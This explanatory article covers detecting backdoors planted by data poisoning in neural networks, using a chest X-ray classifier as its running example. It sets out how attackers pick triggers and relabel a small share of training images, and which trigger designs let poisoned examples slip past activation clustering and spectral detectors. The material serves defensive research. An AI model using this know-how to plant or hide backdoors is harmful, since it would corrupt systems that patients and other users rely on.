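# Detecting backdoors in deployed neural networks from activations and gradients

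## Backdoors, activations and gradients

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Training automatically adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the network's outputs match the labels on the examples. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels, a word, or some other condition the attacker picks. On all other inputs the network does what its users expect, so it can pass its ordinary tests.

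*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoor attacks on image classifiers. One network in the paper classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow Post-it note on it. Much of the later work on finding backdoors uses two kinds of numbers from inside a network, its activations and its gradients.

### A chest X-ray classifier with a mark in the corner

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "normal" to output "normal" whenever an image has a small bright mark in the bottom-right corner. The mark is the trigger, and "normal" is the target label. The attacker picks some pneumonia images from the training set, adds the mark to them and changes their labels to "normal". Each altered image is called a poisoned example.

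The poisoned images show the same cloudy lungs as the other pneumonia images but are labeled "normal", and only the bright mark in the corner distinguishes them. A network can fit both groups by classifying from the lungs when the corner is dark and outputting "normal" when it is bright. It can learn this rule during training without anyone programming it.

The mark has to be something that ordinary X-rays lack, so the letter "L" that radiographers place on many films would be a poor choice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, states that a trojan's trigger must be rare in normal use, since a common one would hurt the model's everyday results and make users suspicious.

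In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) built almost exactly this classifier. The images came from PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection that TensorFlow describes as 5,856 chest X-rays of children, reduced to 28×28 pixels, with 4,708 for training and 624 for testing. The trigger was a bright 3×3-pixel square near the bottom-right corner. Tamang trained the network five times at each level of poisoning and measured its accuracy on unmarked test images and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output.

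| Share of training set poisoned | Poisoned images | Accuracy on unmarked test images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 86.6% | 2.9% |
| 1% | about 47 | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 235 | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 471 | 75.6% | 100% |

About 47 altered images were enough to implant the backdoor. The backdoored network was 0.3 points more accurate than the clean one, a difference of two test images and well within the variation between runs. At 10% poisoning, average accuracy fell, mostly because one of the five runs reached only 46.8%, for reasons Tamang could not establish. The other four averaged 82.8%, still below the clean network. Heavy poisoning may therefore lower accuracy detectably, but an attacker who gets 98.9% success with 1% poisoning has little reason to poison more.

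Images of 28×28 pixels are much less detailed than hospital X-rays. *Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger public collection, 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases, and a standard 121-layer network. The trigger was a few black pixels, added to 40% of the training images, a much larger share than Tamang's. On clean images, the network trained with the 3×3 trigger reached an AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect) of 0.851 at best, compared with 0.846 for the unpoisoned network.

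An ordinary test set misses the backdoor because none of its images contains the trigger that activates it. Gu and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the buyer runs the model on held-out images and accepts it if accuracy reaches an agreed level. A backdoored model reaches that level because it classifies clean images accurately. Even with a few triggered images in the test set, the score would barely change. When Nwadike and colleagues mixed them in at one per thousand, the network's best score was 0.852, and at one per hundred it was 0.847. It dropped visibly only at one in ten, to 0.761.

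A tester also cannot try every possible trigger. A 3×3 patch fits into a 28×28 image in 676 positions, and with 256 shades of grey per pixel there are about 3×10²⁴ possibilities, not counting other sizes and shapes. Many near-copies of a trigger may work as well as the original, which makes the search slightly easier, but a blind search through inputs is still hopeless, and this is the main reason to look inside the network.

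### Activations and gradients in a network of three units

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation for that input. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the activations of layer *i* form a vector *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ holds the weights, *b*ᵢ the biases, and φ is the simple function. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change from image to image.

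Here is an invented network small enough to work out by hand. It receives two numbers: *x*₁, the cloudiness of the lungs, and *x*₂, the brightness of the corner, each between 0 and 1. The hidden layer has two units, and φ replaces negative sums by zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁)
*h*₂ = max(0, 3*x*₂ − 1)

One output unit computes a score, *s* = 2*h*₁ − 4*h*₂ − 1. Above zero means "pneumonia", below zero "normal".

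| Image | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score *s* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, no mark | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.6 | pneumonia |
| Healthy, no mark | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | normal |
| Pneumonia, marked | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | −5.4 | normal |

The healthy patient and the marked patient get the same answer, but from different activations. One X-ray gets "normal" because *h*₁ is low, the other because *h*₂ is high. Detectors that work on activations look for this kind of difference. Real networks can contain units much like *h*₂. In the last convolutional layer of one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. They found no such units in the early layers of those networks, though they had found them in the first layer of a simpler network for handwritten digits. Whether an inspector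 finds such units can therefore depend on which layer they read.

A gradient measures how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Two kinds of gradient matter here, and they are easy to confuse.

The gradient with respect to the input measures how the score changes when the image varies and the weights stay fixed. For the marked X-ray, a small increase in the cloudiness *x*₁ raises the score by 4 times that increase (2 × 2), while a small increase in the brightness of the corner lowers it by 12 times that increase (−4 × 3). The score is therefore three times as sensitive to the corner as to the lungs, although a pneumonia test should depend on the lungs. On a real image, the same calculation gives one number per pixel. Nwadike and colleagues used a related method, Grad-CAM, which turns gradients at a chosen layer into a heat map. The map centred on the lungs for a clean X-ray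 and moved to the trigger for the marked version. Finding the trigger this way requires already having an image that contains it.

For the unmarked pneumonia X-ray, the gradient for the corner is zero because *h*₂ is switched off and a slightly brighter corner does not switch it on. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes around one input. If the corner starts half bright, at 0.5, the gradient is −12. A search for unknown triggers, called trigger inversion, follows such gradients step by step toward a pattern that flips the answer, so its success can depend on where it starts. Images suit this kind of search because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) that cannot.

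The gradient with respect to the weights measures how the loss changes when the weights change slightly and the image stays fixed. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. Training repeatedly computes this gradient and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

The small network shows how a poisoned example changes the weights. Suppose that early in training the corner unit *h*₂ already exists, but its output weight is still 0 instead of −4. The marked pneumonia image then scores 2.6, which the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts to a 93% probability of pneumonia. The attacker's label is "normal", or 0%, so the error is 0.93. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for an output weight equals the error times the activation that the weight multiplies, which gives 0.93 × 2 = 1.86 for the corner unit and 0.93 × 1.8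 = 1.68 for the lung unit. A training step of size 0.1 moves the corner weight from 0 to −0.19 and the lung weight from 2 to 1.83.

The change to the lung weight makes the network worse at detecting pneumonia, but unmarked pneumonia images push the weight back up, and in Tamang's 1% setting they outnumber the marked ones by more than seventy to one. They do not change the corner weight, because its gradient is the error times *h*₂, and *h*₂ is zero for all of them. Only the poisoned examples change it, and they all push it in the same direction. Once it reaches −4, the loss on the marked image is close to zero and the weight stops changing.

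### Three detection questions

The word "detection" covers three different tasks. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, separate the search for malicious samples from the search for a backdoor in a model, and also separate checks that run while the model is in use from checks that have no time limit. In terms of the X-ray classifier, an inspector may want to know:

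- Which of the training images are poisoned?
- Does this finished model have a backdoor?
- Does the X-ray that has just arrived carry a trigger?

Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. A day of X-rays without triggers is no evidence that the model is clean, because the attacker may be waiting to use the backdoor. A detector can also establish that a model has a backdoor without finding any of the training images that put it there.

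The tasks also differ in whether they require white-box access, clean data or a reference model. White-box access means access to a model's weights and internal computations. Without it, an inspector can only send queries and read the outputs. Clean data are examples known to contain no trigger and to have correct labels. A reference model is a trusted copy, earlier version or base model that the inspector compares with the suspect model.

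| Question | Training set | Weights | Clean data | Reference model | Are queries alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which training examples are poisoned? | Yes, all of it | Yes, for methods that read activations | Helpful, not always necessary | No | No |
| Does the finished model have a backdoor? | No | Yes, for most methods | A small set for most trigger inversion; none for statistics on the weights | For methods that compare weights | For some methods |
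| Does the arriving input carry a trigger? | No | Only for methods that read activations | Usually a small set, to decide when to raise an alarm | No | For some methods |

The entries are typical requirements, and individual methods depart from them. Tamang, who looked for poisoned training images, assumed full access to the model and the training set, but no knowledge of the trigger, the target label or the number of altered images. For finished models, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, found that statistics on the weights are fast and need no input images, but work best on small models and with a set of comparable models. Another approach trains a second classifier to recognise models with backdoors, which according to Vassilev and colleagues requires thousands of specially trained models. Checks on arriving inputs need less access. STRIP,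 for example, overlays the incoming image with others and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously stable, as it would if a trigger overrode everything else in the image. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, point out that such checks add delay and false alarms to every use of the model.

Abad and colleagues call a clean held-out set a standard assumption in the field, but they think it is unrealistic to expect the user of a downloaded model to have clean images from its training set. It is more reasonable to expect images of the same general kind. A hospital, for example, has plenty of X-rays, although someone still has to confirm their labels.

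### What the buyer of a finished model can ask

A hospital that buys a classifier usually receives a finished model, or only access to an online service. Unless its contract says otherwise, it does not receive the training images, so it cannot check them for poisoned examples.

This situation shaped the largest public test of backdoor detectors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched the TrojAI programme in 2019 and concentrated on already trained models. Reese and colleagues explain that organisations get AI from vendors or open repositories, or adapt someone else's model, often with little or no view of the original data. The programme's test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and tested whether detectors could identify which ones had them. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed also start after training, and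 fewer than 5% belong to the group that includes checks made before training.

Owning the training images does not always help either. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) considers a clinic that wants to adapt a large medical image model to its own task. The clinic sends clean, labelled images to a service provider and gets back a learned prompt, a small set of numbers that steers the model. A malicious provider can plant a backdoor while making the prompt. Inspecting the clinic's images would not reveal it, because the poison was never among them. Earlier work that *BAPLe++* builds on used this attack on several medical models and reached success rates above 90% without reducing accuracy on clean images.

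Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a network with a backdoor for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish ones. Its accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly higher than that of a backdoor-free network retrained the same way. When the trigger was present, accuracy fell to 61.6%. The backdoor survived the retraining, although it became weaker and less precise.

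### Adversarial examples, accidental bias and drift

A classifier can misclassify an X-ray for several reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and a detector may mistake these errors for the effects of one.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered after training so that a model gets it wrong. The model may have no backdoor. In the small network, a faint pneumonia with *x*₁ = 0.3 scores 0.2, just above the threshold. Lowering the cloudiness to 0.24 brings the score to −0.04, which is classified as "normal". The corner unit plays no part. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas an attacker inserts a backdoor deliberately. Adversarial changes can be hard for people to notice. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), altered X-rays changed the models' predictions substantially, while clinicians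 frequently saw the same diagnostic content as before.

The two differ in origin in principle, but they can look alike from the outside, especially when a single patch works on many images. Reese and colleagues describe this as a persistent difficulty in TrojAI, because when pasting a patch on an image causes a strong misclassification, either could be the cause. The test teams tried to make the two easier to tell apart by training models that were accurate and hard to fool with adversarial examples. Detectors still raised false alarms, often because of the model's ordinary mistakes.

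Accidental bias comes from the training data without any attacker. To demonstrate this, Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, in *Batch x-ray*, assembled a dataset whose pneumonia images come from children and whose normal images come from a different source. A network trained on it can score well by telling the two sources apart, without detecting pneumonia. Sometimes a small pattern is enough to trigger such a shortcut at will, which makes it a natural backdoor. It differs from a planted backdoor only in that nobody intended it, and intent cannot be determined from the weights.

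Drift is a change in the inputs to an unchanged model. For example, the hospital may buy a new scanner or start to see different patients, so that its images no longer resemble the ones the network learned from. Drift tends to lower accuracy on ordinary patients, so a fresh set of correctly labelled X-rays can reveal it. That set would miss a backdoor for the same reason the original test set did. Tamang therefore lists adversarial examples and drift as outside the scope of a detector for poisoned training images.

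### True positives, false positives and AUROC

Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag items that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Suppose a detector scores nine X-rays. The four poisoned ones score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four poisoned images. Its true-positive rate, the share of backdoored items it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the five clean images, so its false-positive rate, the share of clean items it flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 clears the clean image but misses another poisoned one, so the true-positive rate falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%.

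AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the chance that a random backdoored item scores above a random clean one. The four poisoned and five clean X-rays form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The poisoned images with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five clean ones, the image with 0.6 scores above four, and the image with 0.3 scores above three. The poisoned image therefore has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

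The items in these rates can be training images, whole models or arriving X-rays, depending on the detection question. A rate of 90% over models therefore can't be compared with 90% over images.

AUROC can also overstate how well a detector works when poisoned items are rare. In one of Tamang's runs, the training set held 235 poisoned and 4,473 clean images, and one detector reached an AUROC of 0.941. Only 73 of the 235 images it ranked as most suspicious were poisoned. On average, a poisoned image ranked above 94.1% of the clean images, but the remaining 5.9% amounts to about 264 clean images, more than the total number of poisoned ones.

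## Finding poisoned training examples by their activations

### Two routes to one label

Anyone with the training set can look for poisoned examples by comparing the activations of examples that share a label. This assumes that the network reaches the label through different internal features for clean and poisoned examples, so their activations fall into separate groups. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reason in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that an ordinary example of the target class activates the features the network has learned for that class, while a poisoned example activates the features of its original class and those of the trigger.

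In the small X-ray network, for example, the healthy image has the activations (0.4, 0) and the marked pneumonia image has (1.8, 2), although both are labeled "normal".

Natural variety within a class could also split its activations, just as a trigger does. Chen and colleagues expect this to matter less. The network must learn to separate clean pneumonia images from clean healthy ones, and the poisoned images stay near the class they came from. It doesn't have to separate different kinds of healthy image. To test this, they merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned images still separated from the clean ones with 99.9% accuracy.

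Poisoned and clean examples are much harder to separate by their pixels than by their activations. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, splitting the raw images into two groups sorted 58.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.97% when splitting by activations.

### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues has six steps and needs no clean data.

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
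2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by label.
4. Reduce each example's activations to a few numbers. Chen and colleagues used ten, because distances between points become less informative when each point has thousands of coordinates.
5. Split the examples of each label into two clusters.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

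The split used k-means, a standard algorithm that picks two starting centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

Suppose eight training images have the label "normal". Three healthy images have the activations (0.2, 0), another three have (0.4, 0), and two marked pneumonia images have (1.8, 2) and (2.0, 2). With only two numbers per image, step 4 is unnecessary. The provisional centres start at (0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0), a poor choice because both lie among the healthy images. In the first round, the centre at (0.4, 0) gets three healthy images and both marked ones, and moves to their average, (1.0, 0.8). The three healthy images at (0.4, 0) are now closer to the other centre and switch to it. The centres settle at (0.3, 0) for the six healthy images and (1.9, 2) for the two marked ones.

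K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Without the marked images, it would split the six healthy ones into two groups of three. Whether the method raises an alarm therefore depends on step 6, for which Chen and colleagues tried three approaches.

The simplest way to tell whether a class is poisoned is to compare the sizes of its two clusters. A clean class tends to split fairly evenly, while in a poisoned class the smaller cluster holds roughly the poisoned share, which in this example is 2 of 8, or 25%. The rule needs a size limit below which a cluster counts as suspicious. Clean classes in the experiments split as unevenly as 30/70, so a limit above 30% risks false alarms.

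The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, the score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is the average distance to the other cluster. A healthy image at (0.2, 0) has *a* = 0.12 and *b* = 2.63, which gives 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Real activations form less distinct clusters. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

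The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and then use the new network to classify that cluster. A network trained without the bright corner would classify both marked images as "pneumonia". Chen and colleagues divide the number of examples that keep their label by the number that go to the most common other class, and treat the cluster as poisoned if the result is below 1. The poisoned clusters in their experiments scored 0.13 or less and the clean ones 3.5 or more. The drawback is the computation needed to train the network again.

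They reported perfect separation on two other datasets. In the traffic-sign dataset, the trigger was a sticky note on stop signs, and in the film-review dataset, it was a signature at the end of positive reviews. A person can check such a result by looking at the flagged cluster. In the traffic-sign case, a cluster labeled "speed limit" consisted of stop signs with notes on them.

### Spectral signatures

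*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) uses the same activations but scores each example instead of clustering them. If a small poisoned group lies far from a large clean one, the activations vary most along the line between the two groups, and the poisoned examples lie furthest out along it.

For each label, the method computes the average activation vector *ā* and subtracts it from every example's activations *a*ᵢ. The centred vectors become the rows of a matrix. Its top right singular vector *v* is the direction, with length 1, along which the rows vary most. An example's score is its squared projection on that direction:

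τᵢ = ((*a*ᵢ − *ā*) · *v*)²

The eight "normal" images have the average (0.7, 0.5), and *v* comes out at about (0.63, 0.78).

| Images with the label "normal" | Activations | Centred | Score τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three healthy | (0.2, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.49 |
| Three healthy | (0.4, 0) | (−0.3, −0.5) | 0.33 |
| Marked pneumonia | (1.8, 2) | (1.1, 1.5) | 3.45 |
| Marked pneumonia | (2.0, 2) | (1.3, 1.5) | 3.94 |

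The inspector must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from every class. With a limit of two, it removes three images from the poisoned class here (both marked ones and a healthy one) and three from each clean class. The final step is to retrain the network on the remaining images.

Tran and colleagues also prove when this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Removing the highest scores is then almost certain to remove the poison if

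‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μs are the average activations of the two groups. At ε = 25%, the averages have to lie about 4.9σ apart, and at 5% about 11σ. A smaller poisoned group has less influence on the direction *v*, so it has to lie further away. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes of 5,000. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, with a pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In 14 of the 16 settings in their main results, removal left ten or fewer poisoned images. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without poisoned images.

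### What robust covariance adds

The direction in which activations vary most may not be the one that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 100 along one direction, perhaps because the photographs differ in brightness, and a variance of 1 along another. If 5% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 6 along the second direction, the variance there rises only to about 2.7. The top singular vector still points along the first direction, so the scores fail to detect the poisoned examples.

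*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that the clean examples vary equally in all directions. In the example, whitening shrinks the brightness variance to 1, while the other direction keeps its variance of 2.7 and becomes the top direction. Whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples (their variances and how they vary together), but the inspector does not know which examples are clean. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, whose result a minority of corrupted examples can shift only slightly.

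Such an estimator needs roughly as many examples as the square of the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 examples per class, and the activations have 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first greatly reduces the number of dimensions. After whitening, it scores the examples with a formula that gives extra weight to the strongest directions without relying on a single one. In one test with 250 poisoned images, this left 30 of them in the training set, while scoring by the top direction alone left 97.

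SPECTRE improves most on the original spectral method when there are few poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger. With between 64 and 256 poisoned images, the original method removed clean images instead of poisoned ones and made the backdoor stronger. SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely in every case they plotted for this trigger, though it still requires an estimate of the share of images that are poisoned.

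### Forty runs on chest X-rays and photographs

Tamang combined the two 2018 methods and tested them on the PneumoniaMNIST chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10. The trigger was the same bright corner square in both datasets. Each dataset had five training runs at each of four poisoning rates (0%, 1%, 5% and 10%), for forty runs in total. The five runs in each set differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

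The clustering part reduces the activations to ten dimensions, splits each class into two clusters, and flags the smaller cluster if it contains at most 35% of the class. The spectral part computes the scores τ and converts each into a percentile rank within its class, because raw scores from different classes are not comparable. The fused score is the average of the rank and the flag, with the flag counted as 1 or 0.

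| Dataset | Training set poisoned | Target class poisoned | Clustering true-positive rate | Spectral AUROC | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 3.7% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16.2% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28.0% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
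| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the fused AUROC was at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate, mostly because of the clustering. At 10% poisoning, the clustering flagged 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each run and no clean ones. Those flags alone give an AUROC of about 0.998, so the spectral ranks added nothing at that rate. Tamang claims an improvement only over the spectral method.

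Requiring both methods to agree made detection worse. In one run at 5% poisoning, clustering found all 235 poisoned images without a false alarm, while the agreement rule found 145. The rule flags only images in the top 10% of their class by spectral rank, so it could flag at most 145 of the 1,449 images labeled "normal".

When 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, and the spectral method's AUROC was close to chance. The backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images.

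### The poisoned share of the target class

The two datasets differ in how much of the target class the attacker replaces. Let *q* be the share of the training set that belongs to the target class before the attack, and *p* the share that the attacker takes from other classes, marks and relabels. The target class then makes up *q* + *p* of the training set, and *p* of that is poisoned. Its contaminated share is

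*p* / (*q* + *p*)

In PneumoniaMNIST, 1,214 of the 4,708 training images are "normal", so *q* = 0.258. At 10% poisoning the formula gives 0.10 / 0.358, or about 28%, which matches the count of 471 poisoned images among 1,685. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so *q* = 0.10 and the formula gives 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%.

The 35% limit could explain why the clustering failed. Even if k-means separated the poisoned CIFAR-10 images from the clean ones, each cluster would hold about half the class, so neither would be under the limit and the method would flag nothing. The poisoned share of the class, *p* / (*q* + *p*), reaches 35% when *p* ≈ 0.54*q*, so the method would start to miss a perfect split at 5.4% poisoning on CIFAR-10 and at 13.9% on PneumoniaMNIST. Consistent with this, clustering still worked at 5% on CIFAR-10, where the poisoned share was 33.3%.

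Tamang did not check how k-means had divided the images, so the explanation is unconfirmed, but other experiments support it. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, found that activation clustering with a fixed size limit sometimes detected nothing even though the clusters separated almost perfectly. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, also poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with a fixed patch, and their version of activation clustering found 99.5% of the poisoned images. They used a larger network, but their result shows that poisoned and clean activations can separate at a 10% poisoning rate.

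Raising the limit would not solve the problem. A limit near 50% would flag many clean classes, and once poisoned images are the majority, the smaller cluster is the clean one. Guo and colleagues found that the AUROC of activation clustering fell to zero when poisoned images made up more than half of the class. Counting the labels would help on a balanced dataset like CIFAR-10, because the attack doubles the target class from 5,000 images to 10,000, but a hospital may not know how many images each class should have.

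Activation clustering can also work poorly when the poisoned share is very small. Guo and colleagues got good results at shares of 20% to 30% but poor ones below 10%, because k-means handles clusters of very unequal size badly. Tamang got a much better result, 99.6% at a share of 3.7%, which suggests that performance depends on how far apart the clean and poisoned groups lie in a particular network.

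### Why the spectral scores fell

The spectral scores don't use the 35% limit, and Tamang reports their failure on CIFAR-10 as unexplained. The percentile ranks account for part of the low AUROC, because even a clean class has a top 10%, so clean images from other classes rank as high as poisoned ones.

At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, a perfect ordering would put the 5,000 poisoned images in the top half of the target class, with an average rank of 0.75. They would outrank all 5,000 clean images in that class but only 75% of the 40,000 images in the other classes, so the AUROC could not exceed (5,000 × 1 + 40,000 × 0.75) / 45,000 = 0.78.

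On the X-rays, the same calculation gives maximum AUROCs of 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three poisoning rates. Tamang measured 0.986, 0.940 and 0.894. The spectral scores therefore separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly within the target class, and AUROC fell because ranks were compared across classes. This comparison also explains why only 73 of the 235 top-ranked images in one run were poisoned, since the top 5% of both classes together contained about 72 images from the target class and 163 from the clean one.

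The ceiling does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, because 0.545 is well below 0.78. The 0.545 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58 within the target class alone.

The method's geometry suggests a possible cause. The proof by Tran and colleagues requires a poisoned share below one half, and at one half the average lies midway between the two groups. If two healthy images in the small network have activations (0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0) and the two marked ones have (1.8, 2) and (2.0, 2), the average is (1.1, 1). The healthy images then score 1.80 and 1.48, and the marked ones score 1.48 and 1.80. The groups are as far apart as before, but squaring the projections removes the sign that shows which side of the average each image is on. Tamang did not test this. If it is the cause, a plot of the projections before squaring would show two separate groups.

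### False alarms on clean photographs

On the unpoisoned X-rays, Tamang's clustering flagged no images in any of the five runs. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged none in three runs but 1,731 (3.46%) and 1,499 (3.00%) images in the other two. The data were the same each time, so the number of false alarms depended on the random seed.

Tamang has no confirmed explanation but suggests that the network sometimes learns subgroups within a class, such as near-duplicates or different kinds of the same object. The numbers are consistent with a single class splitting unevenly. Out of 5,000 images, both 1,731 (34.6%) and 1,499 (30.0%) fall under the 35% limit, and Chen and colleagues had already seen clean classes split 30/70.

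The good results on X-rays also come from a narrow test. The images measured 28×28 pixels, the network was small, and every poisoned image had the same bright square in the same place. Tamang released the software, aegis-scan, as open source but has not tested it with hospital staff.

### Triggers that vary or cover the whole image

A fixed patch is an easy case for the premise, because every poisoned image has the same extra feature. Hou and colleagues compared activation clustering with their own method, FLARE, on CIFAR-10, using other triggers and other ways of changing the labels, always with 10% of the training set poisoned.

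| Trigger | New label | Found by activation clustering | Found by FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | One target label | 99.5% | 100% |
| Different pattern for each image | One target label | 99.9% | 100% |
| Warping of the image | One target label | 90.4% | 98.1% |
| Second image blended over the whole picture | One target label | 0% | 100% |
| Trigger only on images of the target class | Correct label kept | 0% | 100% |
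| Fixed patch | The next class in order | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed patch | A random label | 0.7% | 100% |

Activation clustering still worked when triggers differed from image to image, which suggests that a network can learn one internal feature for a whole family of patterns. Clustering failed on the blended trigger here, but the trigger's size may not be the reason. Guo and colleagues used brightness ramps and waves that cover the whole image, and clustering detected them about as well as it detected patches when the poisoned share was moderate.

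Detecting poisoned examples by their activations assumes that the network relies on different features to classify them than it does for clean examples of the same class. This assumption is weaker when the attacker adds the trigger to images of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, because those images also have the normal features of the class.

The zero for relabelling each class as the next one is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues relabelled handwritten digits in the same way (marked 3s became 4s, marked 4s became 5s) and found almost all of the marked digits, so the labelling scheme cannot be the only reason for the failure. Hou and colleagues found that the layers where clean and poisoned examples separate depend on the attack. With the fixed patch and this relabelling, clean and poisoned photographs were clearly separated in the early and middle layers but mixed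 in the deeper ones. Activation clustering uses the last hidden layer, which Chen and colleagues chose because it worked best on digits.

Activation clustering can miss a backdoor because clean and poisoned images don't form separate groups, or because its rule for judging the clusters is poor. Measuring the separation directly helps distinguish these causes. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained networks with ten kinds of backdoor on four image collections. For the nine that involve poisoned training data, they computed silhouette scores from the true division into clean and poisoned images, so the scores didn't depend on a clustering algorithm. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the fixed patch scored 0.51, the blended image 0.47 and warping 0.38. Clean and poisoned images formed separate groups for all three triggers, including the blended image,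 which activation clustering missed entirely in the experiment by Hou and colleagues. The rule for judging the clusters may have caused that miss.

Warped images scored lower partly because they formed several groups, one for each original class. A method that splits a class in two is designed for only one poisoned group.

Separation also varied with the images. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs reduced to 80×80 pixels, the blended trigger scored only 0.02, although the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time. Results on very small images therefore may not carry over to hospital X-rays.

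For some successful backdoors, the activations of poisoned and clean examples hardly separated. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, an attack that keeps the correct labels scored −0.01 and still succeeded 98.9% of the time. Attackers can also design poisoned examples so that their activations overlap with clean ones, and one such attack scored 0.05 and succeeded 92.2% of the time. The premise therefore doesn't hold in general, at least for the last hidden layer.

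A low silhouette score may mean that the attack failed rather than that the backdoor is well hidden. When Tajalli and colleagues moved the warping trigger to a different type of network, a small vision transformer, its silhouette score fell from 0.38 to 0.20, but its success rate also fell, from 98.5% to 22.1%.

### Reading more layers and testing each cluster

FLARE collects activations from every layer instead of choosing one. It records the most unusual activation in each channel (a group of units that detect the same feature across the image), combines these values into one vector per image, and drops the last layers if they separate the clean images by class. It then splits the whole training set into two groups and flags the more tightly clustered one as poisoned.

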